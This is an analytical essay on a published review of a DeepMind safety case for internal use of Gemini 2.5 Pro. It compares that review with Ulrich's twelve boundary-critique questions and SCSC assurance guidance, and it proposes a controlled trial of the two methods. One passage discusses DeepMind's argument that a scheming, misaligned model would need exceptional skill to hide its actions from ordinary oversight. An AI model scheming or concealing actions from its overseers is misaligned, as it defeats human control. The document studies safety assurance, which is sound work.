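The reviewers judged the case as a document that supports a deployment decision, and by that standard these gaps are serious. Some of them matter much less if DeepMind wrote the case only as research. The paper uses "model X" and "deployment Y" as placeholders, which is acceptable in research, but a manager approving a real deployment needs to know what X and Y are.

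### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at hiding its actions. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where people had caused great harm without hiding anything.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let through a single bad change to an important system.

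The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample under the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss is not, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's argument was about deliberate scheming. DeepMind could fairly exclude them if its headline claim were restricted to scheming, but it was not. An AI system that helps to write software for billions of devices could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's through a simple error, and whether the safety case has to address that error depends entirely on its scope.

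### The twelve questions applied

The following table is this reference's own analysis, and the reviewers did not organise their findings this way. In the table, "the project" in Ulrich's questions means the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and the safety case defending that use. The entries on what DeepMind wrote rely on Barrett and colleagues' account.

| Question | What DeepMind wrote | What the reviewers caught | What remains unasked |
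|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Implied that staff would use the model for AI research and safety work | No account of which teams would use it | Whether the people who gain also bear the risk |
| 2. Purpose | The model could not cause severe harm | Unclear whether the case supported a decision or was research | Little |
| 3. Measure of improvement | No severe harm, without a threshold | No definition, and no reason for leaving out lesser harms | Whether many small, separate harms should count |
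| 4. Decision-maker | Described no governance structure | Nobody identified with authority to veto a deployment | Who should be able to change the definition of severe harm |
| 5. Resources | Relied on ordinary human oversight | No details of tools, access or oversight | Little |
| 6. Decision environment | "Internal deployment" | Could mean a laboratory or all of Google; assumptions about the outside world missing | Which checks the company should be unable to override |
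| 7. Expert | Relied on its own researchers and published papers | Need for outside reviewers and proof that safety staff are competent | What people who have lived through failures could add |
| 8. Expertise | Tests of the model and an informal analysis of threats | Tests covered the model alone; no log of hazards or targets for reducing risk | Whether knowledge from outside engineering counts |
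| 9. Guarantor | Test results and ordinary oversight | Neither is enough without checks on the company's processes and culture | Who checks the reviewers |
| 10. Witness | Nobody, as far as the reviewers report | Billions of people use products the model might affect | Who speaks for them |
| 11. Emancipation | Published the argument and the tests | Developers should publish their cases and answer reviewers' challenges | What outsiders can do if they reject the assumptions |
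| 12. Worldview | Left society to decide which harms are severe, in a separate paper | DeepMind must still state a threshold | How society would decide, and whose view prevails until it does |

The reviewers dealt well with six of the questions: those about purpose, measure of improvement, resources, decision environment, expertise and guarantor. They dealt with five others in part and barely touched the question of a witness. Two of the eleven components in their description of the system are people, and both work for the developer.

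The reviewers handled legitimacy somewhat better than one might expect of an engineering method. They recommend publishing safety cases so that anyone, including outsiders, can criticise them. In an appendix, they warn that AI could extract far more from the emails, searches and location records that Google holds, and call the resulting damage to privacy and democratic norms a severe harm. Their own definition would not count this harm, because it covers only money, deaths and casualties. Ulrich's question about worldview might have led them to notice the conflict.

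Most entries in the last column concern whose harm counts, whose knowledge counts and who can object. None describes a new way for the model to malfunction, so the twelve questions would have added very little to this review if DeepMind had asked only for a list of technical faults.

### An existing checklist would have found most of it

Engineers didn't need a new method to find the main gaps either. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published a free guide almost five years before the review. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) asks the writer of an assurance case (a safety case is one kind) to communicate:

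- the boundary of the system
- the criteria for acceptable performance, with reasons
- assumptions about how and where people will use the system
- the limits of the case's validity

It also calls for the case to inform particular decisions, such as whether to deploy. Someone who compared DeepMind's safety case with this guidance could have found that the case lacks a system model, doesn't define "severe harm", describes the deployment vaguely, sets a loose validity period and leaves its purpose unclear.

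Barrett and colleagues each read the safety case and wrote down their doubts before the structured work began. Together, their notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. This suggests that a careful first reading can find a good deal in a few days, but the reviewers had studied the method the week before, so it does not show what they would have found without it. In the remaining months, they produced a description of the system, a definition of severe harm and worked-out counterexamples, all of which a developer could use to improve the case.

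Engineering guidance can also show when one group bears the risk of something that benefits another. SCSC compares airbags with self-driving cars. An early American estimate was that airbags had saved 4,000 people and killed 60 who would otherwise have survived. The benefits and the risks both fell on people in cars. With a self-driving car, the passenger gains a convenient journey while cyclists and pedestrians may bear a larger share of the danger. SCSC says that an argument weighing risk against benefit must take this into account. An engineer who followed that advice would ask Ulrich's question about beneficiaries even without knowing his work.

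The guidance differs from boundary critique over who decides whether to accept a risk. SCSC lists members of the public, such as the cyclists, among the people an assurance case should inform, but gives them no part in that decision. It leaves the decision to the duty holder, the person or organisation legally accountable for the risk. The duty holder has to respect people's reasonable expectation of freedom from harm, but can accept even an "excessive" risk for the sake of its benefits.

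### Who decides what counts as severe

DeepMind had written in an earlier paper that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. It did set two boundaries, counting the permanent destruction of humanity as severe and any harm that happens regularly as not severe. By the second, a fatal self-driving car crash is not severe, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

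The reviewers replied that DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers, even though society has no agreed definition. This is right, but the reviewers then had to choose a threshold themselves. They consulted New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale on which severe harm starts at 101 deaths, and settled on more than 100. An incident that killed 70 people would exceed New York's threshold of 50 but not theirs. Both sources require a single incident. The reviewers kept that condition without discussing it, so their definition also leaves out the 800 scattered chatbot deaths.

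Reviewers cannot avoid boundary choices. If they could, it would be sensible for them to check only whether an argument holds and leave those choices to elected governments, as a safety engineer might propose. Barrett and colleagues had to make one before they could assess severity. They made it openly and gave their sources, which is roughly what Ulrich asks of experts. New York's legislators do have a democratic authority that DeepMind and its reviewers lack. But a company that leaves the question to society needs some way to find out what society decides, and neither DeepMind nor the reviewers described one.

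Reviewers could deal with part of this by adding three questions to their checklists. Who speaks for the people the system could harm? How can those people object, and who has to reply? Who can change the definition of severe harm? An honest answer might be "nobody" each time, but writing that down would at least record the gap. Asking these questions would take far less than four person-months.

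### Why this comparison is weak

Whoever drew up the table already knew the reviewers' findings, and no review asks everything, so the last column was easy to fill. A critic of Ulrich could also list the technical questions that a finished boundary critique left out, such as whether a test was large enough. The findings could be sorted differently too. The vagueness of "internal deployment" appears under decision environment, but it could as easily count as a finding about beneficiaries or resources.

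One safety case cannot show how the two methods compare in general. The reviewers picked an unusually clear case, and both methods might have failed on a vaguer one. The effort was also unequal, since the reviewers spent months on their work and a table takes a few days to fill in.

Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the review, so its conclusion that the method worked well should be confirmed independently. The reviewers also found that people with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more problems on first reading, so the review's success may owe as much to the reviewers' experience as to the method. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, but SCSC warns that this can replace a positive bias with a negative one.

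The comparison is also unfair to boundary critique. Ulrich and Reynolds describe it as a participatory process, in contrast to experts setting boundaries on their own. One analyst filling in twelve rows is much closer to the expert approach. An airline worker who spent the CrowdStrike outage rebooking stranded passengers might know which systems fail together, and might have added a hazard that neither the reviewers nor the analyst identified.

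### A fairer trial

A proper trial would use separate teams that had not seen each other's work or any published review of the same safety case. It would vary the method and the participants independently, because otherwise nobody could tell whether any improvement came from Ulrich's questions or from inviting different people.

| | Specialists only | Specialists and people the system affects |
|---|---|---|
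| Engineering checklist | Team A | Team B |
| Ulrich's twelve questions | Team C | Team D |

Suppose the organisers obtain 12 safety cases and set up four new teams for each, making 48 reviews. At four person-months each, the reviews would take 16 person-years. Limiting each review to ten working days would cut this to 480 days, or a little over two years of one person's time. The organisers should balance the teams for experience, otherwise assign specialists at random, and give every team the same amount of training. They would have to seek out the affected people instead of relying on a random sample.

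To know how many gaps each team missed, the organisers could plant ten in each safety case. They might delete the validity period from one and leave the contractors who rate a model's answers out of another. People with no stake in either method should choose the gaps, because a list of purely technical ones would favour the checklist. Each method's 24 reviews would then cover 240 planted gaps. Suppose the checklist teams found 60 percent of them and the teams with Ulrich's questions found 70 percent. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large in only about 2 percent of trials. This calculation treats the gaps as independent, but one good reviewer may find several, so a real trial would probably need more teams.

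Planted gaps cover only what the organisers thought of, so judges should also grade everything else the teams found. Before grading, an editor would have to rewrite the findings in plain language, because a word like "witness" would reveal the method. The judges would mark which findings were real, which would change a decision and which were false alarms. Engineers and affected people should grade separately, and the organisers should publish both sets of grades. If engineers alone decided which findings mattered, the trial would settle in advance the question Ulrich raises.

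The organisers should also record what each developer changed afterwards, because Hutcheson and colleagues doubt how much boundary critique can achieve where power is very unequal.

If Team B did as well as Team D, developers could keep their checklists and just invite more people. If Team C beat Team A, the questions would be worth giving to specialists even when nobody else can attend. If all four teams found much the same gaps, wider participation would be hard to justify as a way of finding hazards, and the case for it would have to rest on legitimacy alone.
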